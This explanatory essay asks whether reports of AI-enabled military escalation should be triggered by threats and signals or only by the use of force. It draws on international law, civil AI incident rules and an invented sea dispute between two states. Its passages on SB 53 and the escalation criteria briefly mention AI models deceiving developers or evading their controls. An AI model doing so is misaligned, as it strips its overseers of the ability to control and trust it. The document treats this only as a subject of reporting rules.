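# Should reports of AI-enabled military escalation be triggered by threats and signals, or only by the use of force?

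## What would be reported, and when: the terms and a test case

AI-enabled military escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation between states in which an AI system selects, recommends, communicates or carries out part of the action. It can happen without anyone intending it. A commander may order a strike that software proposed, or a machine may do something at sea that the other side reads as the start of an attack. Governments have long used hotlines and advance notices of exercises to warn one another about dangerous military events. They are now starting to build similar channels for AI, but have not published what would trigger a warning. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for dangerous AI incidents. The analyst Paul Triolo noted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that they would still have to agree on a threshold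 for using it.

For military AI, the dispute is over whether reporting should begin only once someone has used force, or earlier, when a state threatens force or moves its forces in a way that others take as a warning. Earlier reporting would let governments file reports before anything has been hit, but they would also send and receive many reports about threats and movements that come to nothing.

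### What the systems do

Most military uses of AI have little to do with firing a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists supply convoys, equipment maintenance, training simulators and recruitment among these uses. The systems that matter for escalation are tools that help commanders plan and choose targets, tools that search intelligence for threats, and uncrewed vehicles that can carry on when they lose contact with their operators.

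The Maven Smart System, a targeting tool that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military, takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around a possible target and a blue outline around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted two Pentagon officials. One said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The other said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. Both officials were promoting the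 programme, and neither said how many of those targets human analysts would have found without it.

Similar software searches sensor data and communications traffic for signs of a coming attack that an analyst might miss. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) cite reports that the security consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested machine-learning tools for anticipating an adversary's aggression. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making.

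An uncrewed vehicle is not necessarily AI-enabled, since a person may be steering it from a distance. Some do carry AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems from public data of 2019 to 2024, in the air, on land, at sea and in headquarters. They include the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to pick it out, and Ghost Fleet, a group of American surface vessels. The paper classes both as deployed.

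All this mostly concerns how armies fight once a war has begun. Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI might help start one. In automated self-defence, the machine's own response begins the fighting, for example when autonomous underwater vehicles from two navies meet and react to each other. In decision support, people still decide, but they rely on a prediction or recommendation from software. Erskine and Miller predict that a more direct role for AI in such decisions is "imminent and inevitable", though AI already has an indirect role through intelligence analysis.

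### Signals, threats and force

A signal is words or conduct from which another state infers intentions or resolve. Speeches, military exercises and the arrival of a warship can all be signals, even if the sender did not intend to convey anything.

A threat of force is a narrower category, covering express or implied messages that a state will use armed force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits both threats and the use of force. Realised force is armed force that a state has used, rather than only threatened or prepared. For example, loading a missile onto a launcher is preparation, and very likely a signal, but it becomes realised force only when the state fires the missile at someone.

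A "threat to the peace" is different from a threat of force. It is a finding that the Security Council can make under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and it allows the Council to use its binding powers. The Council can make this finding even if no state has threatened another, so a civil war may qualify. A threat of force does not necessarily lead to this finding.

"Reporting" also covers three different activities. Monitoring means collecting and recording events, whether or not anyone else hears of them. Notification is a report that one state sends to another state or to an international body. Public reporting makes the account available to anyone. For example, a navy that logs every close encounter at sea is monitoring. Its government is giving notification if it telephones the other state's government about one of them, and reporting publicly if it holds a press conference. It could be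 sensible to set a very low threshold for monitoring and a very high one for public reporting.

The bar for reporting consists of a trigger, which is the condition that obliges or permits someone to make a report, and a threshold, which is the level of severity or probability at which that condition is met. For example, the trigger could be "loss of control over an armed drone" and the threshold could be "for more than ten minutes."

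### Incidents and hazards

Civil regulators have already had to choose between waiting for harm and acting on warnings. The most widely available vocabulary comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out its definitions after a review of more than 30 standards, laws and frameworks. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm means injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain other legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and near misses count as hazards. Both categories have a "serious" grade, which covers incidents that cause a death and hazards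 that could plausibly lead to one.

The list of harms does not include escalation. If two states come much closer to war but nobody is hurt, nothing is damaged and no one's rights are violated, the episode can count as a hazard at most.

The OECD also runs a public monitor that applies these definitions to the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models read the coverage of an event and classify the event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then classify each article about the event in the same way, and if the labels differ, the event gets the most common one. In the terms above, this is monitoring with public reporting, and it doesn't involve notification by any government.

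In May 2025 the monitor picked up news that the British navy planned to deploy Lura, an AI system from the German company Helsing that would listen for Russian submarines through hundreds of small underwater drones. Lura had harmed no one. The event went down as a hazard, and the machine-written explanation in OECD's *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* gives escalation of conflicts as one of the things to which such a deployment could plausibly lead. (The OECD adds that the monitor's contents are not its official views.)

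The models gave different classifications to four stories published on the same day about the same drones. They filed the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's story as "complementary information", meaning background. They filed the stories from Radio Sarajevo, the Bosnian site Raport.ba and the Ukrainian agency UNN as incidents, on the grounds that the drones were helping to protect critical infrastructure.

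Some of that is plain error, since guarding a cable does not harm it. The majority's answer is more troubling for anyone who wants to borrow the definition, because nearly any weapon or military sensor could plausibly lead to injury or to a worse conflict. If states used the OECD's hazard definition unchanged as a trigger for military notifications, the announcement of a purchase would meet it.

### The gap in the civil rules

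The OECD's monitor covers military systems but is not binding, and rules with legal force generally exclude them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents call for an international response, and applies it to ten cases. One case was the Israeli military's reported use of two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets in Gaza. It was ruled out at the second step, which screens out incidents in excluded domains, before the questions about harm were reached. Gomez and colleagues took these exclusions from existing regulation rather than proposing their own. They also note that jurisdictions disagree about how far the exclusion for military and national security uses should reach.

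Even if lawmakers dropped the exclusion, the civil rules would fit escalation poorly, because the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI models, usually require a report only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues, who assessed the rules as of April 2026, found one trigger that clearly works without confirmed harm. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around controls. The AI Act also has a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. No binding AI framework requires anyone to report a near miss.

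The numbers in SB 53 are also a poor match for military escalation. One threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. A clash that sank a patrol boat with twenty sailors aboard would fall below it, even though it could lead to war between two countries the same day.

There is no agreed trigger for reporting AI-enabled military escalation, and existing law does not provide one for threats and signals or for the use of force.

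### Five events at sea

People who argue about "threats" often mean different things by the word, and a fixed example makes misunderstanding less likely. Two invented states, Corvia and Meland, dispute a stretch of sea, and Corvia has declared a line across it. Within a couple of weeks, five things happen.

(a) Corvia's defence minister warns that autonomous drones will strike any ship that crosses the line.

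(b) A Corvian drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate their movements among themselves, exercises beside the line.

(c) An uncrewed Corvian vessel locks its fire-control radar on a Melandian frigate. Fire-control radar guides weapons onto a target, so the frigate's crew have to consider that the vessel could fire at any moment. The vessel does not fire.

(d) An AI decision-support tool in Meland's headquarters wrongly reports that Corvia is preparing an attack, and Meland's forces go on alert.

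(e) An uncrewed Corvian aircraft sinks a Melandian patrol boat.

We assume that in (c) and (e) AI aboard the craft chose the target. The Melandian crews could not know this, because from a frigate, a vessel that a Corvian officer is steering remotely may look exactly like one that is steering itself. A reporting rule that applies only to AI would have to work despite this uncertainty.

Event (a) is an express threat of force, but AI plays the smallest part in it, because a human minister made the threat and AI is present only in the weapons the minister described. Event (b) is a signal, and whether it is also an implied threat depends on the context. After the minister's warning it looks like a rehearsal, but in a quiet year it might pass for routine training. In event (c) the danger is much closer, and a machine's misjudgement could lead to the use of force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues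 give the example of an AI system on a border patrol that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends that soldiers do.

Event (d) differs from the others because Corvia has sent no signal; the error happened inside Meland. Corvia can see Meland's forces going on alert, and that is now a signal to Corvia, possibly an alarming one. Only Meland can explain it. If an officer catches the mistake in time, (d) is a near miss.

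Event (e) is realised force. None of the five events is automatically a threat to the peace, because the Security Council has to make that finding.

In the OECD's terms, (e) is an incident, and a serious one if any of the crew died. Events (b), (c) and (d) are hazards, and (a) probably is too, because the monitor classed a planned deployment as a hazard. The OECD's categories therefore separate (e) from the other four events but do not distinguish a speech from a radar lock. The "serious" grade does not separate the four hazards either, because it depends on how bad the possible harm is, and all four could plausibly end in deaths.

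Three positions differ on which of these events should be reported. Hardly anyone has argued the question in exactly these terms, so each position is constructed from work on related questions. All three concern notifying others, and a government that would notify others only of (e) may still want its own staff to log the rest.

| Event | Force only | Threats and signals too | Conduct, not words |
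|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Minister's warning | No | Yes | No |
| (b) Swarm exercise | No | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Radar lock | No | Yes | Yes |
| (d) False warning and alert | No | Yes | Yes |
| (e) Sinking of the patrol boat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

States report only (e) under the narrowest position and all five under the broadest. Under the middle position, they report (b) to (e) but not the words in (a), however menacing. The middle position includes (d) because Meland's forces moved. If an officer had immediately dismissed the tool's false alarm, there would have been no outward conduct to report.

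## The case for reporting only force that has been used

If states had to report only the use of force, Corvia and Meland would exchange no reports until the patrol boat sank. That would be too late to help the crew, but a government could still have good reasons to prefer this rule. Most of the arguments for it come from the drafting of AI laws for civilian companies and from international lawyers, who were asking whether threats are illegal rather than whether anyone should report them.

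### Force is easier to observe

When the patrol boat sinks, there is a wreck, a position and a time. Corvia may deny that the aircraft was its own, and Meland may not know whether AI chose the target, but neither can easily deny that a boat sank. The minister's speech also has a date, but nobody can tell from the transcript whether it was a threat.

Kleczkowska (2023), in *Threats of Force and International Law*, studied cases in which states complained of threats, and found that identifying a threat requires judging whether the other state intends to threaten force and whether the threat is credible. To judge credibility, governments have looked at the other side's record, military strength, reputation and public support for a war. Governments sometimes misjudge credibility. In 1962 India dismissed China's threats over their Himalayan border as a bluff, and China attacked on 20 October.

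Military movements are no easier to interpret. Roscini (2007) explains in *Threats of armed force and contemporary international law* that warships off another country's coast may be preparing an attack, applying pressure or doing something lawful, and that only their government's intention separates the three. Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court, that American exercises near its borders were meant to intimidate it. The court decided in 1986 that, in the circumstances, the exercises did not break the ban on threats. An officer watching Corvia's drone swarm would have to make the same judgement in minutes, without hearing legal arguments from either side.

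When Gomez and colleagues designed their flowchart for civil AI incidents, they considered making intent a criterion. They left it out, partly because investigators can rarely determine intent when they first sort a case.

All this is a good reason not to report the minister's speech in (a), and perhaps not the exercise in (b), but a much weaker reason to ignore the radar lock in (c). A warship's sensors can record the time and bearing of a fire-control radar, and the crew can report it without deciding what Corvia meant. Sturchler (2007), in *The Threat of Force in International Law*, also rejects the idea that "threat" is hopelessly vague. "Force" is hard to define too, but lawyers have spent decades clarifying it case by case and have hardly begun to do the same for threats.

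### There are too many threats

In 2017 and 2018 the United States and North Korea threatened each other for months, and Kleczkowska notes that neither accused the other of breaking Article 2(4). Threats are an ordinary part of how some states communicate.

Other governments may treat even vague statements as threats. In 2006 Iran wrote to the UN Secretary-General that phrases such as "use all the tools at our disposal" were unlawful threats of force. According to Roscini, Iran also argued that news stories that a state was considering force could amount to a threat if the state's officials refused to deny them. If a reporting rule used that standard, a spokesman who answered "no comment" when asked about such a story could trigger an escalation report.

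Some threats also never end. A Swedish ordinance of 1983 threatens force against foreign submarines found submerged in Swedish waters, and a Chinese law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part II* points out that the deterrence policies of nuclear-armed states also contain threats. A rule that covered standing threats would apply every day. Gomez and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the psychological harm that chatbots do across large populations: if the trigger is permanently met, escalation becomes meaningless, but if officials don't apply it, they lose sight of the risk.

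Restricting reports to AI-enabled threats would probably not help much, because so many people in the US military use Maven that almost any American threat now involves AI at some stage. The staff receiving the reports would still find the radar lock mixed in with the speeches.

This argument supports a high threshold, but not necessarily the use of force. The number of wasted reports would depend on how often threats lead to force and on whether the rule covers every menacing remark or only a few kinds of conduct.

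### Some threats may prevent wars

Romana Sadurska, a legal scholar, defended threats in a 1988 article, "Threats of Force", which Roscini summarizes and rejects. On her reading, the UN Charter exists mainly to preserve peace and security, not to free states from outside pressure. It prohibits force because force leads to instability, wider conflict and massive abuses of human rights. Even a successful threat does not destroy things the way force does, and it may be "an economical guarantee against open violence". Sadurska concludes that a threat is not always unlawful just because carrying it out would be.

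She thought that governments already behaved as if this were true and treated a threat as a lesser wrong. She argued that they tend to accept threats that protect a state's security without overriding the target's self-determination, that vindicate a denied right, or that are prudent and consider the wider community's interests. Her main example was nuclear deterrence, which states regard as compatible with the UN's purposes as long as it discourages aggression.

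Several governments have defended threats in similar terms. Roscini names China, France, Germany, Israel, Tunisia, Britain and the United States. In 2003 the British representative told the Security Council that backing diplomacy with a credible threat "is doing what the United Nations Charter requires of us". Before the Gulf War of 1991, the US Secretary of State, James Baker, deliberately left Iraq with the impression that using chemical weapons could bring nuclear retaliation. Iraqi officials later said that a strong but ambiguous American warning had dissuaded them. If the United States had been required to report its nuclear threats, it would have had to decide whether Baker's warning was one, which would have removed the ambiguity.

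One can infer that states which value threats will not agree to a duty to report them, but neither Sadurska nor these governments were discussing incident reports.

The main legal reply is that the Charter was supposed to make private deterrence unnecessary. Sturchler's history of the drafting shows that "threat" and "force" were meant to describe a single wrong. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had restricted "war", and governments got around this by not calling their military campaigns wars. Sturchler adds that an international system can legitimately ban states from using force to help themselves if it offers injured states an effective remedy. In the Charter, that remedy is the Security Council, through which deterrence was meant to operate. For example, in 1994 the Council authorised states to use force to restore Haiti's elected president, which made the American threat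 against the country's military ruler lawful.

The International Court of Justice took a similar view of the law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, holding that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to use it. Roscini thinks this disproved Sadurska's position. Hood and Cormier (2026), however, argue that the prohibition in Article 2(4) looks comprehensive but is limited in several ways, and they examine how it applies to the threats behind nuclear deterrence.

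Roscini seems to be right about the law, but the case for reporting only force depends more on what states will accept. The Cold War paralysed the Security Council soon after 1945. Sturchler describes how governments came to rely on their own threats, at first because they preferred to and later, once several of them had nuclear weapons, to survive. Governments are unlikely to start reporting those threats now.

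A weakness of this argument is that a threat only works if its target hears about it, so a report to the target would tell it little new. Governments want to avoid admitting that they made a threat, but their targets have no such reluctance. Kleczkowska finds that states report threats against them to the Security Council, even though it seldom does more than acknowledge the letter.

Threats can also achieve what force would. In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to Berlin, where Hermann Göring threatened to destroy Prague from the air. Hácha signed an agreement that put Bohemia and Moravia under German control, and German troops entered on 15 March. A force-only rule would not have triggered a report until the troops crossed the border, after Hácha had signed.

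### A short list is easier to negotiate

Any two governments can probably agree that sinking a ship, shooting down an aircraft and bombing a base are uses of force, but they would take much longer to agree on a list of threats.

The best evidence comes from criminal law. In 1991 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included the threat of aggression in its draft code of international crimes. It defined such threats as "declarations, communications, demonstrations of force or any other measures" that would give a government good reason to believe that another state was seriously contemplating aggression. The commission dropped the crime from the final version in 1996 because some governments thought the concept too vague to hold individuals responsible for it. Roscini cites comments from six of these governments, including Britain and the United States.

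Some governments raised a different objection in the 1950s, when they were trying to define aggression. They opposed including threats because a state could use an alleged threat as a pretext to attack first and call it self-defence. Similarly, if Meland had official reports of Corvia's threats, it could use them to justify a first strike.

But a definition must be much more precise to support a criminal conviction than to trigger a telephone call. States have also agreed to many treaties that prohibit threats, including the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the founding treaty of the African Union, though they have avoided defining the word. Defining force was slow too. The General Assembly adopted its definition of aggression in 1974, 22 years after the Secretary-General had reported on the question. A short list of uses of force would save time only if negotiators kept to obvious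 cases and left out harder ones, such as warning shots and collisions between drones.

### AI laws mostly wait for harm

Lawmakers faced a similar choice when they decided what AI companies must report. Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
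- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An analysis of California's SB 53 by the California State Assembly gives four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury. Another is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. (Lawful activity of the federal government is on the bill's list of exclusions, so the law would be of little use for the Pentagon's own operations.)

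The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts even if no harm has occurred, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The final law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Even lawmakers who generally preferred to wait for harm made an exception for a model that was evading its developer's control.

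These laws are a respectable but imperfect precedent for the force-only position. Gomez and colleagues think that waiting for confirmed harm is a design flaw that makes regulators miss serious risks. They also point out that developers have no measurable standard for when harm to health becomes "serious", so a harm-based trigger can be vague too.

Harm can also occur without force. Before Taiwan's presidential election of March 1996, China fired test missiles into waters near the island's two largest ports. Roscini reports that the stock market fell abruptly and people withdrew their savings and stockpiled food. A rule based on economic harm might have covered the missile tests, although nobody had attacked Taiwan.

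The channel between the United States and China may, like the civil laws, be used mainly for incidents that have caused harm. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA after the September 2026 summit that the two governments would probably concentrate on incidents that injure people or do serious economic damage, for example if AI accidentally carried out a cyberattack that put a hospital out of action. Chan was making a prediction about AI incidents in general, not recommending a rule for military crises. Paul Triolo instead expected the trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which could happen before anyone was hurt.

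### The false alert in Meland

Of the five events, a force-only rule covers only (e). Leaving out the speech in (a) matters little, since Meland heard it anyway. The serious omission is the false alert in (d), the clearest AI failure of the five. The software in (d) was wrong, whereas the machines in (c) and (e) may have done exactly what Corvia wanted. SB 53's exception for deception would not cover (d) either, because the tool's error involved no deception.

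Supporters of the rule could say that a duty to report (d) would be useless when it mattered most. While Meland believes the alarm, it thinks Corvia is about to attack, so it will not call Corvia to discuss a possible software fault. Once an officer finds the mistake, Meland has its own reasons to call, because Corvia can see the alert and may be preparing a response. A force-only rule would allow that call. A compulsory report might expose weaknesses in Meland's warning system to its main adversary. Meland would therefore be tempted to ignore the duty, and Corvia might then feel free to ignore the duty to report (e).

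They could add that a report on the use of force can also cover the decisions that led to it. If the false alert had led Meland to fire on a Corvian ship, the rule could require Meland to explain how it decided to fire, including what the software had recommended.

This is a reasonable answer for false alarms that end in violence, but it does nothing for those that an officer catches in time, and the same tool could repeat the mistake the following month. It also depends on Meland calling voluntarily. Admitting that software nearly started a war is embarrassing, and a government with no obligation to explain might stand its forces down and leave Corvia to guess why they had gone on alert.

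## The case for reporting threats and signals as well

If governments also had to report threats and signals, Corvia and Meland would exchange four reports before the patrol boat sank. Supporters of such a rule can make two arguments. The first is that international law prohibits threats as well as force, so a system that records only force leaves out part of what the law forbids. The second is that a report cannot prevent an attack that has already happened. The first argument comes from international lawyers and the second from researchers designing rules for civil AI incidents, but neither group was proposing a reporting rule for military AI.

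### From "unlawful" to "reportable"

The legal argument starts from Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans threats of force as well as its use. A state can therefore violate it without using force. Roscini adds that a threat is unlawful whether or not it works and whether or not force follows.

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1996) whether international law ever permits states to threaten or use nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion, the court said that a threat of force is lawful only if using that force would be lawful. A state may not, for example, threaten force to obtain another state's territory or to make that state follow a particular political or economic path. No state, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, told the court that it could lawfully threaten force that would be unlawful to use.

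The same reasoning makes some threats legal. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, Margaret Thatcher sent British forces and threatened to remove the Argentine troops. Roscini considers this threat lawful because Britain was responding to an armed attack. The ban therefore doesn't cover everything people would ordinarily call a threat.

The last step in the argument is that a system for recording breaches of Article 2(4) should cover everything the article prohibits, threats as well as force. This is the weak step, because the Charter itself requires states to report some uses of force but no threats. Under Article 51, states that use force in self-defence, and so consider it lawful, must report it to the Security Council immediately. A state that receives a threat may complain to the Council but does not have to.

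So a threat can be unlawful without being reportable. Article 51 also shows that a report need not be an admission of guilt, which helps the case for a broad rule. If the trigger were "an unlawful threat", a Corvian official would have to conclude that Corvia had broken the Charter before filing a report, and no government is likely to accept that. The trigger could instead be factual, such as "a minister says that uncrewed weapons will fire on another state's ships", which an official could report without giving a legal opinion. The law would still be a reason to report threats, even if the trigger didn't mention it.

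Lawyers also disagree about how bad a threat is. Roscini quotes a 1952 report in which the UN Secretary-General compared the difference between threatening and using force to the difference between threatening to kill and murder. In 1950, a member of the International Law Commission had suggested that a threat might be more treacherous than the use of force, since an aggressor who fights at least runs a risk. Kleczkowska argues that Article 2(4) contains two separate prohibitions. In her view, the ban on threats binds states as a treaty rule but is neither customary law nor a peremptory norm, from which states may never depart. If she is right, a system triggered only by force leaves out one of the two prohibitions, though the one with weaker legal standing.

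The legal argument changes what counts as a mistaken report. Suppose Meland reports the minister's warning and Corvia never acts on it. Someone who wants to prevent wars may call the report a false alarm, but someone who wants to uphold Article 2(4) will say it was accurate, because Corvia broke the rule when the minister spoke.

### What counts as a threat

A rule that covers threats needs some idea of what a threat is, and the lawyers' definitions differ on three points.

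Lawyers disagree about whether a threat must contain a demand. The most quoted definition, written by the British lawyer Ian Brownlie in 1963, describes a threat as a promise to use force unless the target accepts certain demands. Roscini thinks this is too narrow, because a delirious dictator who promises to annihilate another state has surely threatened it, even though the target has no way of complying. Kleczkowska agrees with him, but Albrecht Randelzhofer and Oliver Dörr, who wrote a commentary on Article 2(4), hold that a threat must aim at a specific reaction from the target. The minister's warning in (a) meets either definition, because "do not cross the line" is a demand. The radar lock in (c) comes with no demand, so Brownlie's definition would probably exclude it.

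Another is intent, and in particular who judges it. Randelzhofer and Dörr say that it is not enough for a state to believe that another is threatening it. Kleczkowska replies that the state that feels threatened will always decide. Her examples show how broadly states can interpret a threat. In 1962 Pakistan told the Security Council that India had threatened it, citing an Indian government pamphlet that said there was "a limit to patience and tolerance". Cuba complained about an American statement that the danger to the Cuban government came from its own people rather than from the United States. The United States denied that this was a threat.

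AI makes the intent requirement harder to apply. If no Corvian officer ordered the radar lock in (c), and the vessel's software misjudged the frigate, then nobody intended a threat, and on Roscini's account there would be none. The frigate's crew would still be as frightened, and as likely to shoot, as if an officer had ordered the lock. The false alert in (d) is even further from the legal definition, since Corvia did nothing. The legal argument for reporting is therefore weakest for events like these, in which AI may matter most.

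The third point is credibility. The Nautilus Institute's paper on nuclear threats sets a low bar for it, requiring only that the state be able to carry out the threat and have some intention of doing so. Kleczkowska uses "verbal excess" for harsh statements that are not credible enough to be threats, such as those of a weak and distant state with a peaceful history. She thinks recognising such excess early enough may stop the target from retaliating. This is a modest reason to report words. Corvia, for example, might use the channel to explain that its minister had been talking to voters at home.

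The legal definition also partly answers the objection that there are too many threats to report. The Nautilus paper concludes that most nuclear deterrence policies fall outside Article 2(4), because the article covers only threats against a specific target and these policies are directed at the world in general. It makes an exception for India, whose promise of "massive" retaliation is, in context, directed at Pakistan. A reporting rule that required a specific target would exclude most standing nuclear threats, though it would still cover many speeches.

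Lawyers can apply these tests to quite indirect language. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked his French counterpart what France's position would be if states with "modern and terrible means of destruction" attacked it. The Nautilus paper classes this question as an illegal nuclear threat. The paper could draw on the letters and almost seventy years of hindsight, whereas the staff of a reporting channel might have only an afternoon to classify a message.

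### The argument from time

Even a perfect definition of "threat" might not cover military exercises, radar locks or false alerts. The case for reporting them depends on timing.

Roscini distinguishes threats from preparations for an attack. A state that is preparing an attack has already decided to use force, while a state that threatens usually hopes to get its way without fighting. A report of a threat can therefore often arrive while the decision to use force is still open to influence. A report made after the patrol boat has sunk may help to prevent a second sinking, but it comes too late to prevent the first.

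An early report helps only if it tells the recipient something new and someone can act on it. India knew about China's threats in 1962 and dismissed them, so another report of them would probably have made no difference.

The most detailed work on when to report AI incidents before harm occurs is the flowchart for civil incidents mentioned earlier. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, a version of the stress-testing paper, apply eight criteria in order:

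1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident in scope, or does it belong to an excluded domain such as military use?
3. Does it meet one of a few triggers for immediate escalation?
4. Should assessors treat it alone or as part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Does containing it require action in more than one country?
7. Could irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?
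8. Was it a near miss that revealed a poorly controlled risk which other developers or countries share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalation", which mobilises an international response; an "alert", which shares information or offers help; and no action. A near miss can lead to an alert.

The third criterion allows escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. It applies, for example, if a model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or if an AI system has evaded its developer's control. The paper and a shorter summary give three conditions for acting this early. The first is that severe and possibly irreversible harm is highly probable unless someone intervenes. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that the time for intervening is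 short and that no single actor can see the whole path from the incident to the harm. For example, a developer may know that a thief has copied its model but not what the thief does with it. If the developer waits for proof of harm, it will probably be too late to act.

The team then took ten documented incidents through the flowchart. For each one, they asked whether it would have led to escalation, at which step, and what evidence people had at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the answer would change. They found that AI developers sometimes don't have the evidence. For example, an influence campaign linked to Russian military intelligence left no trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors detected it, so a duty on developers to report would not have helped.

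The scope rule removed the only military case, which concerned Israeli targeting. Israel was already using force in Gaza, so the case would have revealed little about early warning even if it had been included. The exercise therefore provides no direct evidence about military threats or signals.

### Do military signals meet the three conditions?

War is severe and often irreversible, so whether the first condition is met depends on how probable war is. The theft of a model's weights is dangerous whatever the thief says about it, but the minister's speech may be a bluff, and a drone exercise usually ends with the drones returning to base. The radar lock and the false alert come closer to meeting the condition, because a single misjudgement could lead someone to fire. But nobody can reliably quantify that risk, and "highly probable" may be too strong even for (c).

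The second condition is a short time in which to act. In (c) and (d) there may be only minutes, so a report that has to pass through two foreign ministries would arrive too late, though a direct line between the two navies might be fast enough. The speech and the exercise leave several days, which is ample time for a report, but this also means they do not need the special treatment that Gomez and colleagues reserve for urgent cases.

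Military signals fit the third condition best. After the radar lock, Corvia can find out whether an officer ordered it, while Meland knows how close its crew came to shooting back. In (d), only Meland knows that its software made a mistake. Each government has information the other needs, and a report could combine what they know. The speech in (a) is different because everyone heard it. Meland doesn't know whether Corvia means it, and a bluffing government will not say so in a report.

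On these conditions there is a reasonable case for reporting (c) and (d), a weaker one for (b), and very little for (a). The triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose are also verifiable events, such as a theft or a loss of control. Their closest military equivalent would be an armed drone that its operators could no longer control, which is a hazard, possibly a terrifying one, but not a threat in the legal sense.

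The fourth criterion, which looks for patterns, may give the broad rule more support. The paper recommends grouping small incidents that share a cause and happen within a set period, because each may fall below the threshold on its own. Corvia's speech, exercise and radar lock happened within two weeks and concerned the same line at sea. An analyst with a record of all three would be more worried than one who had heard only about the radar. But Meland can keep such a record without notifying anyone, so this is mainly an argument for monitoring. It supports notification only if someone outside the dispute, such as a mediator, also needs to see the pattern.

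Supporters could also use the distinction between escalation and alerts. The radar lock might require an urgent call between governments, while the speech and the exercise might only go into a routine bulletin. Someone would still have to read the bulletin, but the people handling emergencies would have less to do.

### Diseases and reactor accidents

Governments have already accepted duties to report some dangers before they know how much harm will follow. The International Health Regulations are the best example. As Gomez and colleagues explain, national authorities ask four questions about an outbreak: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments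 must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, without going through the four questions.

A military version of the health regulations might also have a short list of events that states always report and a few questions for deciding whether to report anything else. The health regulations cover events "caused by or associated with" a disease, so a government does not have to prove the connection before reporting. A similar military rule could require a report whenever an uncrewed vessel was involved and leave the role of AI to be determined later, since a frigate's crew can't tell whether AI is steering the vessel.

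The main problem with the analogy to disease is that governments can bluff about their threats. A laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox whatever the patient's government wants its neighbours to believe. Whether Corvia attacks, however, depends partly on what Meland does next, and Corvia may want its threat to look more serious than it is. It could even use the reporting channel to do this by filing an official notice that its drones will strike any ship that crosses the line. The notice would comply with the rule while repeating the threat.

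Governments also share an interest in stopping an epidemic, even when they disagree over travel bans. But Corvia has no interest in reassuring Meland if the warning was meant only to frighten it.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is closer to military affairs. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor explosion. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. States therefore accepted a duty to report even when a release is only likely, although such accidents are highly embarrassing for the government concerned.

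The convention does not extend this duty to accidents with nuclear weapons, which are not on its list of covered facilities and activities. It says only that states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list. If states follow this precedent for military AI, they may accept a duty to report dangerous failures in civil systems but leave reporting by the armed forces voluntary.

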